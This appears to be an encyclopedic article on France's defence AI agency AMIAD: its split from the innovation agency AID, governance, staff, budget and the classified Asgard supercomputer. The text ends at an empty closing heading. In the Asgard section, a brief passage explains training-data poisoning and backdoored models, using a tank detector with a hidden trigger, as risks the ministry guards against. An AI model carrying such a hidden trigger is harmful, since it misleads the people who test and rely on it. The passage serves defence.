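# AMIAD, France's defence AI agency, and its separation from the Agence de l'innovation de défense

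## Why the ministry created a separate AI agency in 2024

The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) is the French armed forces ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. It has existed since 1 May 2024, with Bertrand Rondepierre as its first director, and answers directly to the minister. Before then, the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), the ministry's innovation agency, coordinated the ministry's work on AI. AMIAD took over that coordination, while AID kept the lead on innovation projects, including those that use AI.

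Many parts of the ministry had started AI projects well before 2024. The ministry employs about 260,000 people across what officials call the "armées, directions et services". The chief of the defence staff commands the armed forces, a procurement directorate buys their weapons, and a secretariat-general runs much of the administration.

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's procurement directorate, buys the forces' equipment, manages the large weapons programmes and employs engineers to specify and test its purchases. One of its technical centres, DGA Maîtrise de l'information (DGA-MI) at Bruz, near Rennes, specialises in information systems and cyber defence. DGA-MI already had AI teams before AMIAD was created. Their projects included COPAIN, a chat assistant for programmers that runs on a network cut off from the internet. COPAIN appears in AID's activity report,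 *Bilan d'activités 2023* (Ministère des Armées).

A decree of 30 August 2018 created AID, which reports to the head of the DGA. It looks for promising technology, funds research and trials, and helps bring the results into use by the forces. In 2023 it launched about 400 projects, in fields from satellites to underwater drones, and more than 200 of them supported academic research. Fifteen projects were scaled up that year for rapid deployment. Those fifteen probably began in earlier years, so the figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, but most of AID's work was clearly on technologies at an early stage.

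### Defence AI before the agency

The 2018 report on AI by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, treated defence as one of the main fields for AI in France. Rondepierre, who contributed to its defence chapter, told the lower house's defence committee on 29 January 2025 that companies he had approached after training in AI had said AI was not a key subject. He credited the report with changing minds in government and industry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025).

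Anne Le Hénanff, the deputy who reviewed the defence innovation budget in autumn 2024, dated the ministry's first AI roadmap to 2018. Rondepierre dated the breakthrough to 2019, when Florence Parly, then the minister, presented France's priorities for defence AI.

A small unit at AID, the cellule de coordination de l'intelligence artificielle de défense (CCIAD), was responsible for the roadmap. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction N° 13167/ARM/DGA/AID* (2021), which sets out AID's tasks and structure, defines the cell's formal role. The cell stood outside AID's four main divisions. It turned the ministry's strategy into a roadmap, followed the roadmap's execution and coordinated all work on AI. Its head was also the ministry's coordinator for the national AI strategy and reported to the steering committee for defence innovation. The cell's listed tasks did not include building or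 running AI systems.

In June 2023 the cell's head, Michaël Krajecki, told *Le Monde* that the ministry no longer treated AI as a separate subject but as one of the building blocks of everything else. The military spending plan for 2024-2030 had no separate budget line for it. Krajecki listed the priorities as soldiers' health, combat systems that share data, logistics and maintenance, cyber and influence operations, robotics, and intelligence. Less than nine months later, the minister announced an agency dedicated to AI. (*Épreuves de sélection des inspecteurs de sécurité de la défense* (2024), an examination set by the DRSD, the ministry's security and counter-intelligence service, includes the *Le Monde* article in its reading file for candidates.)

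During 2023 the ministry began several trials of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The models drafted notes for headquarters staff, answered personnel questions, wrote code and searched intelligence documents. AID also helped set up a joint AI laboratory with Singapore, backed seven research projects with the computer science institute Inria, and mapped French AI firms that might be useful to the forces.

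By early 2024 the ministry had counted more than 400 "use cases", meaning tasks for which some part of it wanted, was developing or already had an AI tool. It is less clear how many were in service. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then the minister, said they ranged from ideas to projects in development, which would exclude finished products. *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a Ministère des Armées press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, also included projects already operational in the forces. Neither source gave a breakdown. It is fair to infer that few of the 400 had reached users, given what Rondepierre later said about the ministry's weakness at this stage.

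### Artemis.IA, a slow project

Artemis.IA is the ministry's platform for storing and processing very large amounts of data, and military intelligence is among its main users. In June 2023, *Le Monde* still described the platform as a future system. It reported that software from Preligens, a French satellite image analysis company with a €240 million DGA contract, was due to become part of Artemis.IA after several years of laborious development.

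At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the Artemis programme, which he said the ministry had announced in 2022 and entrusted to Thales and Atos, had not yet produced concrete results. He asked whether the delay pointed to a structural difficulty in French AI projects. Rondepierre, who had conceived Artemis in 2015, half-jokingly pleaded guilty. He had seen that the ministry would need bulk data storage and the processors to work on the data. He said "we were probably right a little too early" and that the technology and its environment were probably not mature enough.

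That reading is generous, given that the project was still being criticised ten years after its conception. Rondepierre accepted that the money spent and the speed of execution were open to question, but maintained that there had been some results. The only product he then named was the ministry's chatbot, which AMIAD had delivered in 2024. Still, Artemis.IA is weak evidence against AID in particular, because the idea is three years older than that agency and Bénard's complaint was about the state and its contractors in general.

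### The reasons given, and by whom

Getting AI into service is the best documented reason. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that a need had emerged in 2024 to speed up "mise en production", and that the creation of AMIAD answered it. To put software into production is to run it for real users, with hosting, security approval and maintenance, where a trial only has to work for as long as the trial lasts. Slides from a conference in July 2024, AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), reduce the agency's mission to this one phrase. (The contact address on the last slide is Krajecki's, so the former head of AID's cell was by then working on AMIAD's behalf.)

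In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an official Ministère des Armées interview, Rondepierre said that the ministry's ability to put AI into production for weapons systems had been "quite limited" in recent years and that AI was "no longer in the realm of innovation". This is the closest any official came to explaining why AI should leave an innovation agency. He did not draw the conclusion himself, but if AI is now ordinary equipment, somebody has to supply and maintain it, and AID was organised for a different purpose.

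A second official reason was the need for in-house skills. Rondepierre said at the hearing that the ministry had for decades tended to outsource. He thought this would not work for AI, because an organisation cannot be competent in AI systems without people who can build them. He called the remedy "ré-arsenalisation", after the state arsenals where France once made its own weapons. AMIAD would build some systems itself, order others from industry and develop others jointly with partners. Joint work matters because much of the ministry's data is confidential and cannot simply be given to a supplier.

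Lecornu had compared AMIAD to an arsenal from the start. In an interview with *Les Echos* on 8 March 2024, also in the DRSD file, he said the last French arsenal was the military division of the atomic energy commission, which makes France's nuclear warheads, and that AMIAD would be another. Asked why the state should enter a field that private companies led, he asked whether France could hand the development of AI for nuclear deterrence to a company like Google. The argument is strong for deterrence but weaker for more distant uses, such as a personnel chatbot. Rondepierre acknowledged this when he told deputies that he had no reason to use his own teams where industry could deliver at the right level, price and time.

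The third reason was direct backing from the minister. Rondepierre argued that new ways of working bring mistakes, so the agency needed political cover from the outset, which its place beside the minister provided. The committee's chairman, Jean-Michel Jacques, warned him that there would still be disputes over territory, and that many of the people he dealt with would cite their personal criminal liability as a reason not to follow him, often as an excuse for doing nothing. Rondepierre said he did sometimes meet such reluctance.

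Le Hénanff (2024), in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, wrote that the turning point marked by ChatGPT led to AMIAD's creation. She was writing as a member of parliament, however, and Lecornu did not mention ChatGPT in either the *Les Echos* interview or the speech that launched the agency. The timing does support her account. Lecornu spoke of a strong acceleration over the previous year, Rondepierre spoke of a sharp rise in AI's maturity in 2023, and AID's report for that year describes generative AI spreading through every part of the ministry. Her interpretation is well founded, but it comes from an informed outsider, not the ministry.

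Lecornu, Rondepierre and Le Hénanff did not say that AID had failed. When *Les Echos* journalists asked whether the 2019 plan had been insufficient, Lecornu answered that it had allowed many projects to emerge and that it was time to move on to adulthood. Rondepierre credited the first strategy with several successes. Le Hénanff presented AID as the model for AMIAD, which was to bring together the ministry's AI initiatives as AID does for innovation. By its own measure AID was doing well, with a success rate above 80% on the technical milestones of its planned projects in 2023. Politeness between colleagues may explain some of this praise, and Rondepierre gave most of his explanations after taking charge of the new agency. Still, the record supports the narrower claim that AID's system produced many projects and the ministry wanted more of them in use.

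### From the strategy to the decree

The ministry decided to create the agency before announcing it. On 18 January 2024, it issued an internal instruction setting out its AI strategy. The instruction's reference number ends in "DR", the usual abbreviation for restricted distribution, so it was probably never meant for publication. The Bulletin officiel des armées' later *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence* (2024) shows that the January instruction already named a technical division for the future agency.

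Rondepierre joined on 1 February, three months before the agency legally existed. A graduate of the École polytechnique, the state engineering school with military status, he came from Google DeepMind, one of the leading private AI laboratories. He was returning to the ministry, having earlier worked on the conception of Artemis.IA and on the Villani report. He has said that he saw other engineers making a similar return, which he attributed to the political situation and the appeal of working for the state.

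Lecornu, the armed forces minister, announced the plan on 8 March 2024, in the *Les Echos* interview and in a speech to the students of Polytechnique at Palaiseau, south of Paris. In the text of the speech, *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2024), he said AMIAD would do for AI what the atomic energy commission, which General de Gaulle founded in 1945, had done for deterrence. The new agency would let France master the technology so that it would not depend on other powers. He named Rondepierre as director and promised that the agency would exist before the summer.

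The strategy existed on paper from January 2024 and became public in March. Le Hénanff's report mistakenly dates the presentation to February, but the Ministère des Armées interview gives March, and *Les Echos* introduced its own interview as a preview of the presentation due that same Friday, 8 March.

Decree 2024-376 followed on 23 April. According to a later DGA decision, it appeared in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, on 25 April. It took effect on 1 May. The agency started three months after Rondepierre arrived, a pace he cited to deputies as proof of the will to move fast.

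### The legal form and the three fields of use

According to the decree's title, AMIAD is a "service à compétence nationale", which in French administrative law is a part of the central state with operational duties that cover the whole country. It has no legal personality, unlike the atomic energy commission, which is a separate public body. Lecornu's comparison with 1945 is therefore about ambition and does little to explain how the new agency works.

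AID has exactly the same legal form as AMIAD, but it reports to the head of the DGA, while AMIAD reports to the minister. Under an instruction of 4 September 2024 in the Bulletin officiel des armées, which Rondepierre signed, AMIAD's director reports on his work to an executive committee chaired by the minister, which sets the ministry's AI strategy. Its permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA, the secretary-general for administration and the director-general for digital affairs. The head of the CCIAD had reported to a committee on innovation.

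AMIAD's remit covers three fields of use, which Lecornu set out in his speech and Rondepierre explained to deputies:

- Administration, or "IA organique", treats the ministry as an enterprise like any other. The chatbot belongs here, as do tools that draft summaries for staff officers.
- Operations, which Rondepierre calls AI "en temps réfléchi" (in reflective time), helps commanders make sense of what the forces collect. A drone sends back images, for instance, and software analyses them faster than a person could, which shortens the time to a decision. Logistics in the field also counts.
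- Embedded AI runs inside weapons and other critical systems in real time, as in missiles or aircraft electronics. Lecornu's examples included a drone that carries on with its mission after jamming has cut the link to its pilot, and a Caesar howitzer that helps its crew lock on to a target and so uses fewer shells.

The technical demands differ a good deal. A chatbot can occasionally be slow or wrong without much harm, while missile software has to work immediately, on limited hardware and without a connection. Each field also falls naturally to a different part of the ministry: administration to the secretariat-general, operations to the defence staff, and weapons to the DGA. All three bodies sit on the minister's committee. An agency inside the DGA had to coordinate the other two, which may be another reason why the ministry moved AI up to the minister's level, though no official has given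 it as one.

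## Which agency does what: AID, AMIAD and the rest of the ministry

AMIAD is responsible for AI projects, and AID kept the lead on innovation. Many projects concern both agencies, because a new AI tool for the forces is both an AI project and an innovation.

The mission of the CCIAD, AID's former coordination cell, moved to AMIAD, and the cell itself seems to have survived the move. According to the September 2024 instruction in the Bulletin officiel des armées, AMIAD has a similarly named "cellule de coordination et de cohérence de l'intelligence artificielle de défense". It keeps a map of the ministry's AI projects and needs, and another of the companies in the field. It also represents AI within AID. The cell belongs to AMIAD's products department, whose head brings together the armed forces and the ministry's other services every three months to keep their AI projects consistent.

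The two agencies drafted an operating charter to settle the overlaps. Le Hénanff wrote in October 2024 that they were finalising it for signature at the end of the year. It was to set out the main principles of organisation and responsibility, describe where their work meets, and define AMIAD's part in AID's procedures. It is unclear whether they signed it. Rondepierre did not mention it at his hearing in late January 2025, even when a deputy asked how he worked with the rest of the ministry.

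That leaves the September 2024 instruction as the most detailed public account of the arrangement. Only Rondepierre signed it, and it was written to organise AMIAD, so it is better evidence of how AMIAD understands the division of work than of what AID has agreed to.

### Five shared areas

Le Hénanff listed five areas in which the agencies work together: research, technical expertise, industry, innovation policy and foresight, and international relations.

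AMIAD's research unit steers upstream work on AI, which is still far from any product, and AID helps it to arrange research investments and fund doctoral theses. The first theses began in autumn 2024, with researchers from the Saclay plateau south of Paris. That year's topics were labelling synthetic data, using trial and error to teach robots to move on the ground, and detecting faked images and influence campaigns. AMIAD also makes research agreements in its own name. On 18 February 2026 it agreed with ENSTA, an engineering school under the DGA's supervision, to set up a joint laboratory for AI in robots and drones (Theatrum Belli, *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*, 2026).

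AMIAD's engineers provide technical expertise to AID, notably on its "projets de technologie de défense", the planned projects that prepare technology for future equipment. AMIAD's director is also the whole ministry's technical authority on AI, which means he gives its reference opinion on technical questions. His technical deputy prepares those opinions. Alain Droniou held that post in October 2026, according to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. AMIAD can also label AI products and, where necessary, certify them. But the instruction does not oblige other services to follow the director's opinion, so its weight probably depends on the minister's support.

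Responsibilities overlap most in relations with industry. AID and AMIAD share their view of which companies matter in AI. Le Hénanff told the defence committee that dealing with companies on AI innovation was AID's job, in liaison with AMIAD. But AMIAD has a partnerships cell that makes its own agreements with companies, and AMIAD also assists the DGA, which defines industrial policy. A start-up could therefore reasonably approach AID, AMIAD or the DGA.

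AID leads on innovation policy and foresight (the study of future technologies and their military uses), and AMIAD contributes to both. The agencies' roles are hard to separate here too, because AMIAD's "Anticipation" department follows developments in AI, takes part in the ministry's forward studies and drafts recommendations.

Le Hénanff expected AMIAD to work on international relations with the AID cell that handles cooperation abroad. AMIAD has since taken a prominent role of its own. Rondepierre and General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, won British, German and Italian support for a NATO centre of excellence on defence AI in Rennes, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). The United States had at first resisted the idea. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié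 à l'IA de défense* (2026) describes what appears to be the same centre, where, from summer 2027, allied countries are to develop and evaluate military AI systems and make them work together.

### From a proposal to a working tool

Le Hénanff's account and the instruction together imply a route for an AI project that starts outside the ministry. A company or group of researchers takes its proposal to AID, which manages innovation projects. AID and AMIAD's partnerships cell follow the proposal together, and also look for useful AI that nobody has yet submitted. AMIAD's engineers can judge whether the technique is sound. If a trial succeeds, AMIAD's projects department can organise the move into production, or the DGA can make the tool part of a weapons programme.

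The handover is the weak point, because neither document explains who decides that an innovation project has become a product that somebody must host, secure and maintain. Le Hénanff described scaling up innovative projects as a persistent problem across the ministry, despite considerable effort and money. AMIAD exists largely to solve that problem for AI, so it matters whether the charter covers the handover.

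Some projects don't seem to pass through AID. Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD was working with the army's technical section, and that the army had shown several ways to counter drones, including a gun that helps its operator aim, at an exercise in the Larzac, in southern France. He described this as work between AMIAD and the army and did not mention AID.

### Sites, units and staff

AMIAD has three sites. Its management and most of its engineers work at Bruz, on the premises of DGA-MI. Its research unit is at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, and it has a small office at Balard, the ministry's headquarters in Paris. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, opened a new building for the agency at Bruz on 19 June 2026.

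The agency's "pôle technique" is not a department but a collective name for three of them:

- The technical department employs the AI engineers, in four groups, along with software developers, data engineers and security specialists.
- The products and use cases department finds out what the forces and the administration need, and checks that what AMIAD delivers meets those needs. The officer who runs it is also, by default, AMIAD's deputy director.
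- The projects department takes systems from design to deployment and coordinates the subcontractors.

AMIAD forms a team from these departments for each project, and the engineers then take what they have learned back to their groups. The rest of AMIAD consists of the "Anticipation" department, the research unit and a general secretariat.

The 2024 separation changed who directs defence AI much more than who provides its administrative support. AMIAD answers to the minister, but it still relies on the DGA for much of its daily support. The DGA formally employs AMIAD's staff and can make purchases on its behalf. DGA-MI handles part of its recruitment and personnel management, as well as site security.

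Rondepierre began with existing ministry teams. About 50 experts joined from September 2024, he told the January 2025 hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He did not name their former units, but DGA-MI is the most likely source for many of them because it had AI teams on the same site. AMIAD then hired another 50 to 60 experts within a few months, and on 1 January 2025 it had 105 people at Bruz.

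About three quarters of the new posts were technical. Rondepierre wanted 10% of the staff to be military, or about thirty people by the end of 2026. They would be officers with operational experience rather than computer specialists, and after two or three years they would take their knowledge of AI back to the forces. The state's pay scales for digital jobs gave him some flexibility on salaries. He said pay was no longer an obstacle to hiring, although AMIAD could not match private companies.

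The plan was for AMIAD to have 200 full-time posts in 2025 and 300 people in 2026, about 250 of them at Bruz. Current staffing is less clear. An undated job notice from the Ministère des Armées, *Ingénieur en développement embarqué expert F/H*, gives a figure of more than 300 "d'ici 2027" (by 2027). This could mean that the target has slipped by a year, or just the end of 2026.

### The money

Le Hénanff put the ministry's spending on defence AI and data at nearly €2 billion for 2024-2030. This sum covers the whole ministry and pays for buildings and processors as well as AI in command and combat systems. At the hearing, Rondepierre gave a figure of €1.8 billion, and neither explained the difference.

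AMIAD controls only part of this sum. Rondepierre said the ministry had chosen not to transfer all of it. He had some of the money the ministry added for AI when it updated its spending plan, but did not say how much.

The agency's running budget was about €2 million in 2025. That is €10,000 for each of the 200 posts planned that year, so it can hardly include salaries, let alone computers or large contracts. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives the agency a budget of €300 million, without a source. The ministry's €2 billion, spread over seven years, is about €285 million a year, and the trade site may have attributed that annual figure to AMIAD alone.

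In the state budget, AMIAD's own line is in programme 212, which covers support for defence policy, while the defence innovation budget, about €1 billion in 2025, is in programme 144. In November 2025, *Amendement n° II-2424* (Rimbert, Laporte and colleagues, 2025) proposed moving €10 million from the diplomacy part of programme 144 to AMIAD. That would have been large relative to the running budget but small relative to the ministry's AI effort. It is hard to establish how much of the innovation money goes to AI. Le Hénanff complained that the budget documents spread AI research across several headings and recommended a clearer presentation.

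### Weapons programmes and the chatbot

The DGA still runs many of the programmes in which AI matters most. The 2025 budget bill allowed €700 million in new commitments for the planned combat drone. When Frank Giletti, an opposition deputy, asked Rondepierre how much of that was for AI, Rondepierre gave no figure and said that this programme and many others remained with the DGA and its usual programme teams.

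AMIAD works on the underlying technology instead. Rondepierre was arranging with the air force for AMIAD to test learning algorithms for air combat in training simulators. AMIAD and the air force would consider flying the algorithms only once they worked in the simulators, and he would not give a date.

Getting such software into an aircraft or submarine also depends on its manufacturer. Rondepierre said that AI firms, the large defence contractors and the state would have to work together, and that the contractors would have to design their systems a little differently. In November 2026 the DGA was revising its contract clauses to get open designs that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). If suppliers accept the new clauses, the DGA will have done more to bring AMIAD's work into weapons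 than AMIAD could alone.

The DGA has also kept its own AI specialists. In autumn 2026, DGA-MI advertised for an engineer to plan how AI should fit into weapons programmes (Ministère des Armées, *Ingénieur expert en urbanisation de l’IA*). AMIAD and DGA-MI therefore both have staff on the same site at Bruz who advise on AI in weapons.

Rondepierre counted the ministry's chatbot, GenIAl.intradef, among the products that AMIAD delivered in 2024, but the ministry names the data and AI centre of its secretariat-general for administration as the developer. Both accounts can be true, because AMIAD's projects department makes agreements with the ministry's data centres, which build their own AI tools, to divide the work on joint projects. Rondepierre also told deputies that AMIAD deals with problems common to the whole ministry, such as infrastructure and security approval, and he praised all the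 directorates for working together on the chatbot. Most likely, the secretariat-general's centre built the tool and AMIAD helped to get it into service, though neither has published exactly how they divided the work. AMIAD's list of deliveries therefore includes work shared with other parts of the ministry.

### The criticism of unclear governance

Le Hénanff supported the new agency and approved of its place beside the minister, but she doubted that the ministry had decided who was in charge of what. She cited the relationship between AMIAD and AID as an example of how uncertain the governance of defence AI remained. AMIAD also had to fit in with DGA-MI, the ministry's digital directorate, the joint service that runs its networks, and a separate digital agency. Many of the people she interviewed, particularly those in industry, were worried about this.

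She had also found that several services had started similar projects, some of which could overlap with Artemis.IA, the ministry's data platform. Her remedy was to give AMIAD strong powers, so that it would not become another agency without any.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of her report, where she wrote that AMIAD would not stand above the other services or interfere unduly in their choices, as long as the ministry's work remained consistent overall. An agency can't stop two services from building the same tool unless it can overrule at least one of them.

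Rondepierre preferred persuasion, and told the Assemblée nationale that he had tried from the outset to avoid taking work away from others. He said AMIAD would equip the armed forces without eroding their autonomy, and that they would turn to it for especially complex problems. He talked regularly with the ministry's most senior officials, combined their needs and drew up a roadmap for each field. He called this a balancing act that was working well for the moment. This approach is a sensible way to start a small agency among much larger bodies, but it largely fails to address Le Hénanff's point about duplication, because a service that wants its own tool can still build one.

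AMIAD's director can sign defence contracts. In June 2026, Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest, which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, and put AMIAD in charge of applying the decision. According to the Ministère des Armées' *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), some purchases could take weeks instead of months. The decision covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force, so an office chatbot would probably fall outside it. The decision strengthens AMIAD as a buyer but does not give it a veto over other services' projects.

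### The Commissariat au numérique de défense

In January 2025 the minister announced the Commissariat au numérique de défense, a new body to bring together the ministry's scattered digital services. Le Hénanff welcomed the aim, but told Rondepierre at the hearing that the reform seemed to complicate matters further, and asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep.

Rondepierre replied that AMIAD would join the Commissariat once it had finished growing, and that the ministry could start to consider this from the end of 2026. AMIAD was having to handle its own hosting and other infrastructure, and he thought a common digital operator would let it concentrate on AI applications. He expected to remain attached to the minister after the move.

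The Commissariat began work on 1 September 2025 under General Erwan Rolland. It absorbed the digital directorate, the network service and the digital agency, which until then had belonged to the DGA. The Ministère des Armées' announcement, *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025), was firmer than Rondepierre had been about AMIAD joining, which it scheduled for 2026. It did not include AID among the bodies to be moved. If the plan goes ahead, AMIAD will share an organisation with the ministry's network and software services, while AID will stay with the DGA.

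It is unclear whether AMIAD has joined the Commissariat. The ministry did not mention the Commissariat when it gave the agency its new purchasing role in June 2026, and the undated job notice still describes AMIAD as directly attached to the minister. This suggests that AMIAD had not joined by the summer, but it is not proof, since Rondepierre expected the agency to stay attached to the minister either way. He was still head of the agency in late October 2026, when La Lettre reported on his work for the Rennes centre.

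## The classified supercomputer Asgard

Training AI takes a great deal of computing power, and much of the data that AMIAD's engineers want to use is secret. The ministry therefore bought Asgard, an AI supercomputer on a military site at Suresnes, west of Paris, that is not connected to the internet. The name is short for "Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense", or sovereign architecture for generating AI for research and defence.

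### Why the ministry wanted its own machine

Lecornu announced the project in June 2024 at Eurosatory, a defence trade show near Paris. He called it "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that was not completely secure (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*). An ordinary commercial cloud does not meet that requirement, because the data would travel to computers that a private company owns and administers.

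Secrecy still allows some arrangements with cloud companies. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* contrasts Asgard with the American approach, which combines the Pentagon's own computing centres with classified cloud environments. France chose to concentrate the work in one place under its own control.

The forces' data is also unusual. Commercial models learn mostly from text, photographs and video. A radar image records how surfaces reflect radio waves, and a vehicle in it may look like a handful of bright points. Sonar operators work with sound, and Ruitenberg mentions that French naval analysts want to hear a wrench falling in the hold of a distant ship. Few such images and recordings are public, so a model can only learn to interpret them from the forces' own archives.

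Le Hénanff listed five purposes for the machine in October 2024:

- To create and train "non bridés" (unrestricted) models for military use. Companies usually train their models to refuse some requests about weapons, which would get in the way of an officer planning a strike.
- To avoid depending on foreign models, since nobody knows whether they will remain open source.
- To guard against poisoned training data, biases and hidden backdoors, first of all in the most sensitive fields.
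- To train the software in the ministry's information systems on data that is classified or in a special format, such as radar images and sonar tracks.
- To attract talented people to the ministry and draw defence companies into AI.

An attacker poisons training data by planting examples that teach a model something false. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger. A model might recognise tanks correctly in every test but miss any tank that carries a certain painted mark. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the fault. With Asgard, AMIAD can choose and check the training data itself, but the machine does not clean the data. If the engineers start from someone else's model, they may also inherit its flaws.

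### From a general model to a weapon system

The ministry's plan starts with a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of data. Engineers then specialise it on what Le Hénanff calls "métier" data, which comes from a particular line of military work. For the navy, they might use recordings that analysts have labelled by type of ship. Finally, they build the specialised model into an information system, such as headquarters software, or into a weapon system.

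Asgard is mainly for training models, but the ministry also wants to use it to put them into production. This could suit a tool that analysts consult from their desks over a secure network, but not a missile, which has to carry its own model on a small processor. Engineers would normally have to make that model smaller and test it again on the weapon's hardware.

A model can retain traces of its training data, so the ministry will probably have to treat any model trained on secret recordings as secret. That could complicate using the model in drones that an enemy might capture or in weapons that France exports.

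### Secrecy levels and separate data

The ministry wants Asgard to handle four categories of data:

- "Non protégées" data has no special protection.
- "Diffusion Restreinte" (restricted distribution) data is sensitive but not formally classified.
- "Secret" is the lower of France's two levels of classification.
- "Secret Spécial France" has the same level of secrecy, with an additional marking that reserves the information for French nationals. The ministry cannot share it even with close allies.

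The list does not include "Très Secret", the higher level of classification. Rondepierre called nuclear deterrence the ultimate example of an AI use that stays in the state's hands, and some of that work is probably Très Secret. If so, the ministry would need another computer for it, or a later extension of Asgard. Le Hénanff described the machine as only the "first increment" of the supercomputer project.

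Data can remain separated even when one computer handles several categories of it. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale in January 2025 that the ministry still managed secrets much as it had managed paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical data on equipment and logistics data sat in separate silos with different classifications, and AI would need to combine them. For example, a model that predicts when a vehicle will break down might need both its repair records and details of the operations it took part in. The combined data could be more sensitive than either set alone.

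Rondepierre said that combining the data clashed with the principles of security and information system design, but that the ministry had no choice. He made technical solutions his main task for 2025 and expected questions of working practice, risk and perhaps regulation to follow. Settling those questions may well take longer than installing a computer, because the services that hold the data have to agree to release it.

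### The contract and the opening

On 24 October 2024 the ministry announced that it had awarded the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer manufacturer, and Orange, the French telecoms operator. The site was to be Mont-Valérien, the fort at Suresnes (Ministère des Armées, 2024). HPE and Orange were to deliver the machine in autumn 2025 and have it fully operational by the end of the year. French citizens with security clearance would maintain it.

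The ministry also promised defence companies access to Asgard, where they could process confidential data. At Eurosatory, Lecornu had also offered computing time to the higher education ministry and other government departments. He compared this to how the atomic energy commission (CEA) shared its capacity in the 1960s. Sharing makes better use of an expensive machine, but it leaves less computing time for AMIAD's own projects.

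The money for Asgard was to come from programme 178, the part of the state budget that pays for the preparation and use of the armed forces, and not from AMIAD's budget line or the defence innovation budget. Rondepierre hoped the Commissariat au numérique de défense would eventually supply the supercomputer to AMIAD as a service.

The ministry inaugurated Asgard on 4 September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), which collects press coverage of the event. The machine was not yet in operational use. It is unclear whether it entered full service by the end of 2025, as planned, or which models AMIAD has trained on it since. Army Recognition describes a range of uses, from recognising targets and detecting drones to predicting repairs, but names no system developed using Asgard, so its account is better evidence of such a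 machine's potential than of Asgard's actual use.

### Size, cost and the European record

In June 2024 Lecornu declined to give Asgard's capacity. Le Hénanff could not publish the budget that October because the ministry was still choosing a supplier. The press release announcing the contract did not include the price, the number of processors or the computing power, all of which remain unclear.

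Civilian projects give a rough idea of what large machines cost. The contract for LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer, is worth €387 million (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Alice Recoque, a very large machine for a site near Paris, is a €554 million investment over five years, according to CEA's *Eviden deliver Alice Recoque new European exascale supercomputer*. At those prices, Asgard would have taken between a fifth and more than a quarter of the roughly €2 billion that the ministry planned to spend on AI by 2030, though it probably cost less.

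The ministry called Asgard the most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI in Europe. Each qualification narrows the comparison. The word "classified", for example, excludes LUMI in Finland, a civilian machine that was the fastest in Europe in 2024, with a rating of 380 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Elsewhere in the same press release, the ministry dropped the reference to AI and described Asgard as the largest classified supercomputer in Europe. By September 2025, a ZDNet headline had described it as the continent's most powerful military supercomputer.

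Two other French machines that do classified work have published figures. EXA1 simulates nuclear weapons for the CEA's military division, and Data Center Dynamics' *CEA's Military Applications Division launches EXA1 supercomputer for French nuclear weapons simulations* gives its figures. A smaller machine at the CEA's shared defence computing centre serves other defence organisations, and CEA's *CCMD* gives its specifications.

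The most useful civilian comparison is Jean Zay, which French researchers use for AI. GENCI, the public body that supplies them with supercomputers, extended the machine in May 2025.

| Machine | Main use | Published processors | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgard | Classified defence AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jean Zay | Open research, including AI | 1,456 Nvidia H100 GPUs in the latest extension | 125.9 |
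| EXA1 | Nuclear weapons simulation | 12,960 AMD processors | 23.2 |
| Shared defence computing centre | Classified work for defence organisations | 768 AMD processors | About 2 |

GENCI's figure for Jean Zay is more than five times that of EXA1. A classified AI machine similar in size to Jean Zay would therefore easily be the most powerful French defence computer in the table. The comparison in petaflops is only rough, though, because AI training uses less precise arithmetic than physics simulation, and graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster at it.

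The ministry's claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. They would need to know the capacity of Asgard and of every classified AI machine elsewhere in Europe, and governments have good reasons to hide such machines. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the silence about Asgard itself, because France has published the processor count, computing power and even the electricity consumption of the computer that simulates its nuclear weapons.

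Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that if he had to retrain a foundation model, such as a large language model, for defence, he would need the whole of the "current" computer to do it in a more or less reasonable time. He probably meant Asgard, because he had been discussing the ministry's investments and went on to talk about the computer it was buying. But he was speaking seven months before Asgard's inauguration, so he could have meant an older machine.

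Training a single large model can occupy an entire supercomputer for months. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s would take about four months, with no time for other work.

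Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing power. Asgard is therefore better suited to training on classified and unusual data, the fourth purpose on Le Hénanff's list, than to regularly producing large foundation models. Rondepierre said the investments were enough to provide many services at first, and that more machines would let his engineers repeat and improve their experiments faster.

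### French control and American hardware

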